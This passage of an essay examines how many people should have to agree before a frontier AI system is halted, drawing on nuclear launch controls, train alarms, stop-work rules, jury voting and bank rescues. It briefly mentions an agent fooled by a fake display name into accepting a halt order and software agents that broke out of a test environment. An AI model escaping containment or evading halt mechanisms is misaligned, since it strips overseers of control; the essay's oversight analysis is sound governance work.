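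This arrangement can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each officer independently fails to turn the key on a valid order 10% of the time, and turns it without a valid order 1% of the time. These figures are invented and leave out the codes.

| Arrangement | Valid order carried out | Unauthorised launch attempted |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 90% | 1% |
| One crew of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two of five crews | 99.4% | 0.00001% |

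Requiring a second officer makes an unauthorised launch much rarer but also makes a valid order more likely to fail. Having three more crews than the vote requires more than makes up for that added risk of failure. As with the reactor sensors, the gain would shrink if the officers erred together, for instance by all trusting the same forged message.

A launch centre can also try to stop a launch that others have begun. Wiese quotes an Air Force codes officer, Christopher Picinni, who says that several centres can override one that "attempts to inhibit an authorized launch". The Minuteman system therefore comes close to requiring several centres to launch and only one to stop a launch, though that one has no final veto. This may allow a loyal crew to interrupt a rogue launch without letting a disloyal crew block a genuine one for long.

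A submarine launch, by contrast, reportedly requires the captain and three other officers to take part, and no neighbouring crew can supply a missing vote. If all four are indispensable, any one of them could stop the launch by refusing.

### Always and never

Nuclear command mixes locks and overrides because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Feaver called this the always/never problem, and the Department of Defense says insiders call it the "always/never rule". Each lock or extra key that guards against a detonation the president did not order also creates another way for a valid order to fail. The commanders who opposed PALs were defending the "always" requirement.

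Officials measure both the "never" side and the "always" side. On the "never" side, the chance that a weapon detonates before it has received the signals that enable and arm it must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. Both limits concern accidental detonation, because deliberate misuse is much harder to express as a number. On the "always" side, Strategic Command estimates the probability that the intended crews receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to fire. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes this measure from a declassified instruction.

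Feaver distinguished two ways of handling the conflict. Under assertive control, civilian leaders tightly control the weapons with locks and codes, but an attack could cut them off from their forces. Under delegative control, commanders have the means to fire on their own, which protects against a broken chain of command but relies on the commanders' judgement. Before the weapons had locks, one general worried that his superior, Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command, was unstable and could have launched the force himself.

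### The submarine B-59

In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined and said they preferred to have people watch other people. They divided control of their weapons among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

The most famous story about people acting as keys is set on the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to make the submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have broken out and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused.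 If that is right, the need for unanimity prevented a nuclear strike.

The testimony supports a weaker claim. Orlov said that the captain, Savitsky, mastered his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and then decided to surface. He did not describe a formal vote or a veto. Some other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and their recollections differ on whether a captain could use the torpedo without permission from Moscow. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby, which the captain might have taken for an attack.

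All these accounts date from decades after the event. They make it plausible that a second senior officer helped a frightened captain reconsider, but consultation alone could have done that. The episode is poor evidence that a formal three-key rule worked.

### Which AI decision resembles a launch?

Requiring several keys makes inaction the default, and the consequences of inaction depend on what the keys control. So the gravity of a decision to halt frontier AI does not by itself show that it should need several keys too.

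| What needs several keys | If the key-holders do not agree | Error that becomes rarer | Error that becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | No launch | Unauthorised launch | A valid order fails |
| Halting an AI system | The system keeps running | False halt | Missed halt |
| Training or deploying an AI system | The system stays off | Dangerous training or release | Delay to a safe system |

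Requiring several officers to agree before a nuclear launch is usually safe by default. If they fail to agree on an unauthorised order, the missile stays in its silo. If several authorities had to agree before halting an AI system, a system that may be dangerous would keep running whenever they failed to agree.

Launching a weapon is therefore closer to training or deploying an AI than to halting one. Requiring every key-holder to approve a training run is equivalent to letting any one of them halt it, as the arithmetic of voting showed. On this reading, someone who cites nuclear command as a model for AI is arguing for making AI harder to start.

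Even this parallel is loose, because a launch is a single act that takes minutes, while a model may train for months and then serve customers for years. The key-holders' initial consent would reflect only what they knew at the time, so they would have to renew it, as operating licences for chips would require. They would also need to do more than a launch officer, who compares codes and can easily recognise a mismatch. An AI evaluator has to judge whether strange behaviour is dangerous, and competent people can disagree about that. The Minuteman record, which contains no wartime launch, provides little evidence of how well several people make such a judgement.

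Inaction is not always safe in nuclear strategy either. Supporters of prompt launch believe that an enemy is less likely to attack if it expects retaliation, so they see a force that might not respond as a danger in itself. The American system reflects this belief, because designers who cared only about preventing a wrongful launch would have required all five crews to vote for a launch.

Nuclear practice is more useful for carrying out a halt than for deciding on one. Missile planners let any two of five crews execute an order, with an aircraft in reserve, whereas a single unwilling firm can spoil a halt on an AI agent. An AI halt would be more reliable if whoever ordered it could also reach the system by more than one route, such as through the model provider and the cloud operator, either of which could stop the whole system. Nuclear-style authentication would also help, because a halt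 order with a code that only the proper authority holds would be harder to fake than one that relies on a display name, which was enough to fool the agent in the case Perez describes.

### When stopping does harm

A serious objection to treating a running AI system like a missile in its silo is that leaving the missile there deprives nobody of a service. But if an AI model that hospitals, banks and software firms rely on goes offline without warning, patients may wait longer and security teams may lose a tool for detecting intruders. Neither running nor stopping such a service is a safe default, and letting any one of several people halt it could cause repeated harm.

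The rule can vary with the size of the halt. One key-holder might be able to pause a training run or an internal test, while two of three would have to agree before a service used by millions went offline. The earlier arithmetic supports this. Suppose a missed halt would do $50 billion of damage, with the same error rates and 1% chance of danger as before. If a short pause in training costs $10 million, a missed halt is 5,000 times as harmful as a false one, and letting any one key-holder order the halt gives the lowest expected loss. If withdrawing the service costs $2 billion, the ratio is 25, and requiring two of three to agree gives the lowest expected loss.

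The nuclear system offers no precedent for such a scale, since the president has the same sole authority over one warhead as over hundreds. The calculation also assumes that the damage from a missed halt stays the same. A model with millions of users may do far more harm than one inside a laboratory. If that damage grows as fast as the losses from stopping the model, the ratio doesn't fall, and the calculation no longer supports requiring a second vote.

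Someone would also have to decide which halts count as large. If the developer could classify every halt as large, it could insist on a second vote each time. An evaluator could split the withdrawal of a service into many small halts and order each one alone. A statute could limit both tactics by tying the rule to easily checked facts, such as whether the system has outside customers, and by adding together halts that affect the same service.

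## When anyone may stop, do people stop too often or too seldom?

If any one of several people can halt an AI system, the most worried person decides for everyone, which is a reason to expect too many halts. But in recorded incidents on escalators, in cockpits and on an oil rig, people who were free to stop something dangerous let it run.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take a step alone that affects everyone. They assume that all the members want what is best for everyone and that, on average, they neither overrate nor underrate the step. The step still happens too often, because any one member who overrates it can take it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin thought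 a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

To apply their model to a halt, let V be the halt's true value, which is negative if the halt does more harm than good. Each of n key-holders estimates V with a random error and orders the halt if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one of them orders a harmful halt is:

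P(halt) = 1 − F(−V)^n

Suppose the value of halting, V, is −1, and the key-holders' errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single key-holder orders the halt only if their error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time. Five key-holders all hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one orders the halt 58% of the time. With ten key-holders, this rises to 82%.

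In this model, the probability of a false halt depends on how much harm the halt would do, whereas the earlier comparison of voting rules gave every false halt the same probability.

| True value of the halt | One key-holder orders it | At least one of five orders it | Expected loss with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46% | 95% | 0.10 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.02 |

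In almost any group, someone will order a halt that is only slightly harmful, but such a halt does little damage. A disastrous halt is unlikely, because hardly anyone would mistake it for a good one. The expected loss is greatest for halts in between, which are harmful enough to matter and whose harm is unclear enough for someone to misjudge.

In return, the group rarely misses a halt worth ordering. If V is +1, a single key-holder orders the halt 84% of the time, and at least one of five does so 99.99% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If all five had to agree, they would miss this halt 58% of the time.

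### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, and people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

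A key-holder can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A vote to halt changes the outcome only if nobody else votes to halt, so each key-holder should ask what a halt is worth if all the others have looked at the system and decided against one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a key-holder's estimate of the halt's value should be before voting for it, in a simple case where good and bad halts are equally common. A lone key-holder should act on any estimate above 0, one of two should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four should wait for 1. If four key-holders follow this advice, the chance that they order a halt worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, while the chance that they order a halt worth +1 falls from 99.9% to about 94%.

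The last way to lift the curse is for each person to keep their own opinion but leave the decision to someone else, such as a legal authority or a majority. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, because one person's errors are as likely to prevent a halt as to cause one. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine its result and act accordingly. For AI, key-holders would give up the any-one rule in practice, even if the law still allowed each of them to act alone.

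Bostrom and colleagues concede, against their own principle, that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of those with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that such successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed people closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes up the concession and argues that acting alone has usually done more good than harm.

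This matters for AI because many key-holders would have commercial reasons to keep a system running. Suppose these reasons lead each of five key-holders to underestimate the value of every halt by 1. At least one of them then orders a halt worth −1 only 11% of the time, and a halt worth +1 about 97% of the time. A single key-holder with the same bias would order the worthwhile halt half the time. If key-holders lean towards continuing, the any-one rule corrects for much of that bias, and asking them to conform as well would make them too cautious about halting.

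### Halts that can be undone

All these figures are for a halt that happens once and stays in place. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder when others can undo the step. If a needless halt would do 1 unit of harm spread evenly over 30 days, lifting it after one day cuts the harm to 1/30 of a unit. With five key-holders, the expected loss then falls from 0.58 to 0.02, well below the 0.16 expected from a sole key-holder whose mistaken halt lasts the whole month. This is the main argument for temporary halts that lapse unless others confirm them.

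Undoing a halt does not remove the whole problem, because some of the harm may occur before anyone can reverse it, and reversing it takes time and money. The harm from pausing a training run probably grows roughly in line with the length of the pause. For a service that hospitals use, the first hour may be the worst, because staff have not yet switched to something else. Bostrom and colleagues also warn of a tug-of-war between people who keep reversing one another. If one evaluator halts a model every morning and the others restart it every afternoon, each halt is short but the disruption continues. A rule requiring new evidence for a second halt could prevent this.

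### Passengers who pull the alarm

Passenger alarms on trains let thousands of strangers call for a stop. Perez reports that Greater Anglia, an English train operator, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, a small number for a railway with tens of millions of passenger journeys a year. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Malicious activations reveal little about the unilateralist's curse, however, because it concerns honest mistakes. Railways try to deter abuse with fines, and in 1933 British alarm handles carried a warning of a £5 penalty.

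Fines don't deter a passenger who sincerely believes there is an emergency, and stopping the train at once may put that passenger in greater danger. On the Central line of the London Underground, passengers who climbed out in a tunnel could touch a live rail. Any one passenger can therefore trigger the emergency brake with the alarm only if at least part of the train is at a platform, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014). Otherwise the train continues to the next station, because staff can handle most emergencies better there. On current British trains more generally, Perez explains, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop immediately or continue to a platform.

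On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train as it left Holland Park. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres with its front carriage partly in the tunnel. Passengers pulled six more alarms in the next three minutes. When the driver asked over the intercom what was wrong, people shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". On his screen he saw someone on the platform pulling at the doors and assumed this person wanted to join in. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell to the control room, but nobody had told the driver. He kept the doors shut and walked back through the train to investigate.

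Passengers heard no announcement to the whole train and saw no staff on the platform. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out over the barriers between the carriages. About three minutes after the train stopped, a member of station staff opened a set of doors from the platform, and the driver opened the other doors alongside the platform about a minute later. There was no fire and nobody reported an injury, but another train had stalled in the tunnel behind.

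In hindsight this was a false halt, though a passenger who smelled burning had good reason to pull the alarm. Most of the danger came after the train stopped. The passengers could halt it but could not open the doors. The driver, who could open them from his cab, had misunderstood the problem, and station staff took about three minutes to open the first set from outside. Something similar happened in 2023, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). Smoke entered a departing train, an alarm stopped it with two carriages in the tunnel, and around 100 of its roughly 500 passengers got themselves out while the doors stayed closed.

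An AI halt could go wrong in the same way. If an evaluator stops a service and nobody tells the customers why, or for how long, some of them will improvise, perhaps by switching to a model with weaker safeguards. On railways, the power to stop can also depend on where the train is. AI training likewise has better and worse places to stop. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so a run that pauses at the next saved copy loses little work. A rule could let any key-holder order such a pause and require more agreement for an immediate one.

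### Buttons that nobody presses

In February 2026, riders left a dying man at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, though nobody needed permission to press the stop button. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) ("Footage revealed of the tragic accident in which a man died trapped") reports that more than a dozen people passed him in 22 minutes. Two tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee arrived at 5:21 a.m.

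Two later accidents in the area ended much better. In June, passers-by pressed the emergency stop when an escalator caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On 31 July, the Davis escalator that had trapped the man in February trapped a second rider. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead hit the button and that the rider injured a hand. According to Perez, the escalator was stopped within about two minutes.

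Between the two accidents at Davis, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The campaign may have helped, but the situations also differed. The person who acted in July was a few steps away on the same escalator, while the people walking past in February were on a parallel staircase. The February case is also not typical of how strangers behave. Perez cites a study by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who examined security-camera footage from several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

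Fear of false halts can keep people from making necessary ones. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing it had caught. An AI company that tries to prevent mischief by telling few of its staff how to halt a model takes the same risk.

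Training does not solve the problem either. Pilots are supposed to give up a landing, climb and try again if their approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the aircraft is coming in too fast or too high. Perez cites a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, which found that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Most of the other 97% land safely, so this figure measures how often pilots ignore the rule, not how often ignoring it causes an accident. The figure still weakens the case for relying on reversible halts. A go-around usually takes a few minutes and some extra fuel, and the pilots can then try to land again. If professionals rarely order a halt that is compulsory, temporary and minor, AI key-holders may not order one readily just because they can undo it. Airlines have responded with automated warnings that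 pilots find hard to ignore.

Offshore drilling companies have tried to overcome this reluctance by giving every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt any job that seems unsafe. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this right on 20 April 2010, when the well blew out and killed eleven of them. Earlier that evening, a pressure test had indicated that the well was not sealed. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading, and nobody stopped the job when they went on to replace the heavy drilling fluid that was holding back the oil and gas.

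At Davis, anyone who looked at the escalator could see a man in trouble, but on the rig, the people with the authority to stop had convinced themselves that the well was safe. Giving the same authority to more people who accepted the same explanation would not have helped. A dangerous AI model is likely to resemble the well more than the escalator, since the evidence will often be a strange test result that has an innocent explanation. In such a case, the any-one rule helps only if at least one key-holder judges the result independently.

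### Guards who rely on one another

In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan made a three-part argument that adding guards at a nuclear facility could make it less secure.

1. Each added guard is another person who might turn out to be a thief or saboteur.
2. Guards may become less watchful because they expect the others to notice an intruder. Sagan called this social shirking.
3. Managers who believe that the extra guards have made the site safer may take greater risks, which uses up the benefit.

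All three problems could apply to AI key-holders. An added evaluator needs access to the model and might leak it. A developer that knows five outside bodies can halt its model may release it after less testing. Shirking is the most serious problem for the any-one rule, because the rule's low rate of missed halts depends on every key-holder checking the model.

Adding key-holders leaves a group worse off than one attentive person only if shirking makes each of them much less attentive, or if they take one another's silence as a sign that all is well. In the earlier example, one attentive key-holder recognises 80% of real dangers. If any one of three can order a halt, and they judge independently, the group does worse than that person only if each recognises fewer than about 42%. With five, the figure is about 28%, and with twelve it is about 13%. If key-holders rely on one another's silence,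 their errors are no longer independent, and the group falls behind one attentive person after a smaller loss of attention than these figures suggest.

Sagan's argument also exposes a weakness in the principle of conformity. A key-holder who follows the principle treats the others' inaction as evidence against a halt. That makes sense if the others have examined the system and decided to let it run. But their inaction looks the same from the outside if they have not examined it, or are waiting for someone else to go first. In that case it is not evidence against a halt, yet five key-holders can each be reassured by the inaction of the other four.

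An AI rule could deal with this by requiring each key-holder to record a decision by a deadline, even if the decision is not to halt. They would judge separately before comparing their reasons, so nobody could mistake a colleague's silence for a considered opinion. One of them could also be responsible for investigating each alarm, much as the driver at Holland Park had to find out why the passengers had stopped the train.

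### One person raises the alarm, another decides

Some industries have many people watch for problems without giving all of them the final say on stopping work. At Toyota's car factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, which lights a signal and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then halts unless the leader has dealt with the problem and cancelled the stop.

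After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave oil refinery employees more say in shutdowns than federal law does. Federal law leaves emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Other employees may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court upheld in 1980. Under California's rule, which took effect in October 2017, any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Perez presents this as an answer to the common problem that the person who sees a hazard lacks the power to act on it.

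Both arrangements let anyone raise the alarm and leave the decision to someone more senior. If that person does nothing, Toyota's line stops but a refinery keeps running. Suppose the senior person is unreachable 10% of the time and, when reachable, agrees to stop for 80% of real dangers and 5% of false alarms.

| Design | Real danger, after an alarm | No danger, after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop unless the second person cancels (andon cord) | 82% stopped | 14.5% stopped |
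| Stop only if the second person orders it (refinery rule) | 72% stopped | 4.5% stopped |

By the earlier calculation, the andon design is better if an alarm is fairly likely to be real or if a missed halt would be much worse than a false one. In either design, the second person can still block a necessary stop, through poor judgement or for the employer's benefit. Both designs also depend on that person understanding the alarm. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, warned the control room of high pressure during a toxic leak. Like the driver who heard "fight" for "fire", the staff misunderstood the warning. They attributed it to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, and four workers died. The second person therefore needs enough independent information to check the alarm, and the person who raised it needs a way to object if the answer seems wrong.

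Refineries have good reason to require a qualified operator for a shutdown. Shutting the plant down in the wrong order can release hot, pressurised material, so an untrained person who stops it could cause the accident they fear. An AI training run has no such hazard and can usually be paused at a saved copy, so the andon cord is a better model for it. An agent halfway through moving a company's money or rewriting its files is more like the refinery. If an evaluator cuts it off abruptly, some payments may have gone out and others not, so someone who knows the task may have to decide which step is safe to stop at.

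## When several must agree, does the stop come too late?

In a Californian refinery, the senior operator can delay a shutdown by being out of reach or by refusing to order it. If several key-holders must agree to a halt, more people can delay it in these ways. Key-holders can deadlock because one is absent, because they judge the danger differently, or because one acts strategically, for instance by withholding agreement to win a concession. A remedy for one cause may not work for another. For example, appointing a deputy helps when a minister is absent, but not when the minister is present and disagrees.

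### Key-holders who are out of reach

Suppose there are three key-holders, and the person raising the alarm has a 90% chance of reaching each of them within the hour. The chance of reaching all three is 0.9³ = 72.9%, and the chance of reaching at least two is 0.729 + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. So even if everyone who answers agrees at once, requiring all three to agree would prevent a stop within the hour in 27% of emergencies, compared with 3% if only two must agree. With five key-holders, the chance of reaching all of them falls to 59%, while the chance of reaching at least three is 99%.

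People who miss the first call usually become available later. If three people miss it and each has a 90% chance of answering in each hour that follows, there is a 97% chance that all three will have answered within two hours. Stopping a months-long training run can usually wait that long, but software agents like those that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July can do a lot in an hour.

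The calculation assumes that people are absent independently of one another. But a public holiday or a network failure could make all three unreachable at once, and an attacker could do the same by disabling the channel they share. If they are always absent together, the chance of reaching at least two is only 90%, the same as the chance of reaching all three.

Absence adds to the missed halts that come from poor judgement. In the earlier example, where each key-holder recognises 80% of real dangers, unanimity halts 51% of them if everyone is always reachable and 37% if each person is out of reach 10% of the time. So more than three-quarters of the missed halts in the second case would occur even if everyone were always reachable.

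### Voting as if the others have already agreed

So far we have assumed that key-holders vote only on their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked what happens if jurors also consider when their vote would change the verdict. They showed that a unanimity rule can then do a poor job of protecting innocent defendants, even though people expect it to protect them.

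In a hypothetical jury of twelve, conviction requires a unanimous vote. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, each juror has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and all of them think wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal are equally bad. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they are following their evidence, eleven pieces of evidence suggest guilt and only hers suggests innocence, so she should vote to convict too.

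If every juror reasoned this way, however, they would all vote to convict whatever they had seen, and their votes would reveal nothing. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, jurors whose evidence suggests guilt always vote to convict, and the others do so with probability s. For a jury of n whose evidence is right with probability p, s satisfies:

[(p + (1 − p)s) ÷ ((1 − p) + ps)]^(n − 1) = p ÷ (1 − p)

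The left side measures how strongly the other jurors' votes point to guilt, and the right side measures how strongly a juror's own evidence points to innocence. When they are equal, a juror whose evidence suggests innocence is indifferent between voting to convict and voting to acquit. With p at 80%, s is 29% for a jury of three and 81% for a jury of twelve.

| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
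|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3 | On their own evidence | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| All of 3 | Strategically | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| All of 12 | On their own evidence | Almost none | 93.1% |
| All of 12 | Strategically | 13.9% | 37.2% |
| 7 of 12 | On their own evidence | 0.4% | 1.9% |

When seven of twelve jurors must agree, a strategic juror has no reason to vote against her evidence, because her vote matters only if the others are almost evenly split. Juries under that rule make far fewer wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals than strategic juries that must be unanimous.

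If we treat a conviction as a halt, a unanimity rule is less likely to miss a real danger when people vote strategically than when they each vote on their own evidence. But strategic voting also causes more false halts, which unanimity was supposed to prevent. With only three key-holders, unanimity still produces fewer false halts than requiring two of three would (7.9% compared with 10.4%).

In the model, jurors all want the same thing and vote once, without discussion, and a single vote for innocence acquits the defendant. Real juries deliberate, and if they cannot agree there may be another trial. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both features and finds that jurors can then have good reason to vote honestly, which restores much of the case for unanimity. But Feddersen told Chen (2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people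 had thought.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people, each of whom had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, a little over a third of the people in groups of three whose clue suggested innocence voted to convict anyway, close to the 31% the theory predicted. In groups of six, just under half did, compared with a predicted 65%. Yet the groups convicted fewer innocents under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain this by assuming that people sometimes vote by mistake. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction, so random mistakes make it less likely that an innocent person is convicted.

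*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher standard of proof, and considered both simultaneous votes and votes cast one after another. It groups its results with others in which people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts.

The least realistic assumption for AI is that everyone wants the same thing. A developer that wants to keep selling its model won't vote to halt just because the others probably have good evidence, but an evaluator or a government office might. If a halt needs all three signatures, an official could reason that theirs matters only if the two experts have already seen something alarming, and sign without reading much. Separate written assessments before the vote would guard against this and against shirking.

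### Rescuing depositors in a weekend

American banking law contains an unusually demanding approval rule for emergencies. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, must normally deal with it in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Depositors with more than that may lose money. The systemic-risk exception lets the FDIC protect them too, if doing otherwise would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes who must agree:

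- at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board
- at least two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank
- the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the president

The two boards and the secretary must agree, but the president only has to be consulted. In March 2023 the FDIC had five directors and the Federal Reserve had six governors in office, so the exception needed four votes on each board plus the secretary's approval. Two FDIC directors, three governors or the secretary alone could have blocked it. If each of these twelve people could be reached within an hour 90% of the time, the chance of reaching enough of them would be about 81%. The secretary is the most likely point of failure, because nobody else can replace that vote.

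Officials used the exception after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank lent to technology companies, and most of its deposits were uninsured. A timeline from Rappler, a Philippine news site, covers that weekend.

| Day in March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | The FDIC and the Federal Reserve decide that the bank should go into receivership. |
| Friday 10 | Officials close the bank. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen meets the heads of the other agencies at 1 p.m. Eastern time. |
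| Saturday 11 | The heads of the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC agree to look for a buyer, use the exception and expand emergency lending to banks. |
| Sunday 12 | Two possible buyers withdraw. Both boards vote unanimously for the exception, and the agencies announce it shortly after 6 p.m., as Asian markets open. |

California's banking regulator could order the closure, the step most like a halt, on its own. Several authorities had to agree on how to treat the depositors afterwards. According to GAO, the whole process of invoking the exception took roughly two days.

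Most of the evidence suggests that officials spent Sunday waiting for a buyer rather than for one another's consent. The agency heads had agreed on the plan a day before the boards voted. According to an FDIC memorandum recommending the exception, the Federal Reserve and Yellen were already expected to support it. The memorandum may be a draft, since it also covers First Republic, which was still open. The auction of Silicon Valley Bank had begun only on Saturday night, with final bids due on Sunday, according to *FDIC auction for Silicon Valley Bank kicked off Saturday night* (Monks, 2023).

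Other reports describe a less orderly weekend. Bloomberg Law's *SVB Hunts for a Buyer After Tense, Dragged-Out FDIC Sale Failed* (2023) attributes the failure to an unmotivated seller and infighting between regulators. Semafor's *Why the biggest banks were first shut out of bidding* (2023) cites people familiar with the auction, who said the FDIC had at first excluded the largest banks, which then ran out of time to bid. Both reports concern the sale, which needed no vote on the exception, but disagreement over the sale could still have delayed the rescue.

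The approval rule may also have caused delay indirectly. On Friday the FDIC could not protect the uninsured depositors on its own authority, so it moved only the insured deposits to a temporary bank. Two days later, when New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, the exception was in place and the FDIC transferred all the deposits. One observer told S&P Global (2023) that Silicon Valley Bank would be harder to sell because Friday's approach had begun to break it up. With sole authority to waive the cost limit, the FDIC might have avoided this, though it might also have waited for a cheaper sale.

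The officials who had to agree did so quickly partly because they were working from the same information. Staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve pooled their analysis, and FDIC lawyers sent other agencies their case for the exception before the board met. Sharing analysis this way helps people agree in a weekend, but it also makes their votes less independent, so unanimity on both boards is weaker evidence that they were right than it appears.

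The measures may not have been necessary. GAO thinks they probably helped prevent further instability but cannot separate their effect from the effect of the emergency lending announced the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (updated in July 2026) warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". It notes that two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals. Protecting the uninsured depositors cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, which it recovers from other banks. Officials have invoked the exception six times since 2008, so it is usable despite requiring so many votes. Nobody has a comparable list of occasions when officials wanted to invoke it but could not get the votes.

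Agreement was easy in March 2023 because depositors were visibly withdrawing money, the officials who had to agree were full-time and already worked together, and the markets set a deadline. A decision to halt AI would often lack these conditions, and may lack all of them if it is prompted by a strange result from a model evaluation.

### Grounding every aircraft on 11 September 2001

One person decided within minutes to clear American skies on 11 September 2001. Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre in Herndon, Virginia. The centre stopped all take-offs nationwide at about 9:25 a.m., after two airliners had hit the World Trade Center. According to the final report of the 9/11 Commission (2004), the centre learned from news reports at 9:42 that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Sliney then ordered every aircraft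 to land at the nearest airport, without waiting for his superiors' approval. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident.

Elsewhere in the same agency, a decision stalled because it needed someone more senior. At 9:49 the command centre asked headquarters whether to request fighter jets for United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers had seized about 20 minutes earlier. The official on the line did not know and explained that "everybody just left the room". The flight crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, before anyone at the agency had asked the military for help with it.

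Sliney's order is good evidence that one person with sole authority can act fast, but weaker evidence that the speed saved lives, because hijackers had already taken all four aircraft when he gave it. He also had advantages that an AI key-holder may lack. Controllers could carry out his order immediately, pilots land aircraft every day, and the danger was on television. If he had been wrong, the main harm would have been badly disrupted journeys. Commercial flights resumed two days later.

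### When the disagreement lasts

In both emergencies, nearly everyone involved wanted the danger to stop. The United Nations Security Council is an example of what happens when a party whose agreement is required does not. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Since 1946, the Soviet Union and then Russia have used the veto more than 100 times, and the United States more than 80 times.

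On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. Three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. In June 2025, fourteen members voted for a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, and the United States vetoed it. Deputies or more time would not have changed either result. Russia's veto also shows the problem with letting a developer block a halt on its own model, since Russia could veto a resolution against its own invasion.

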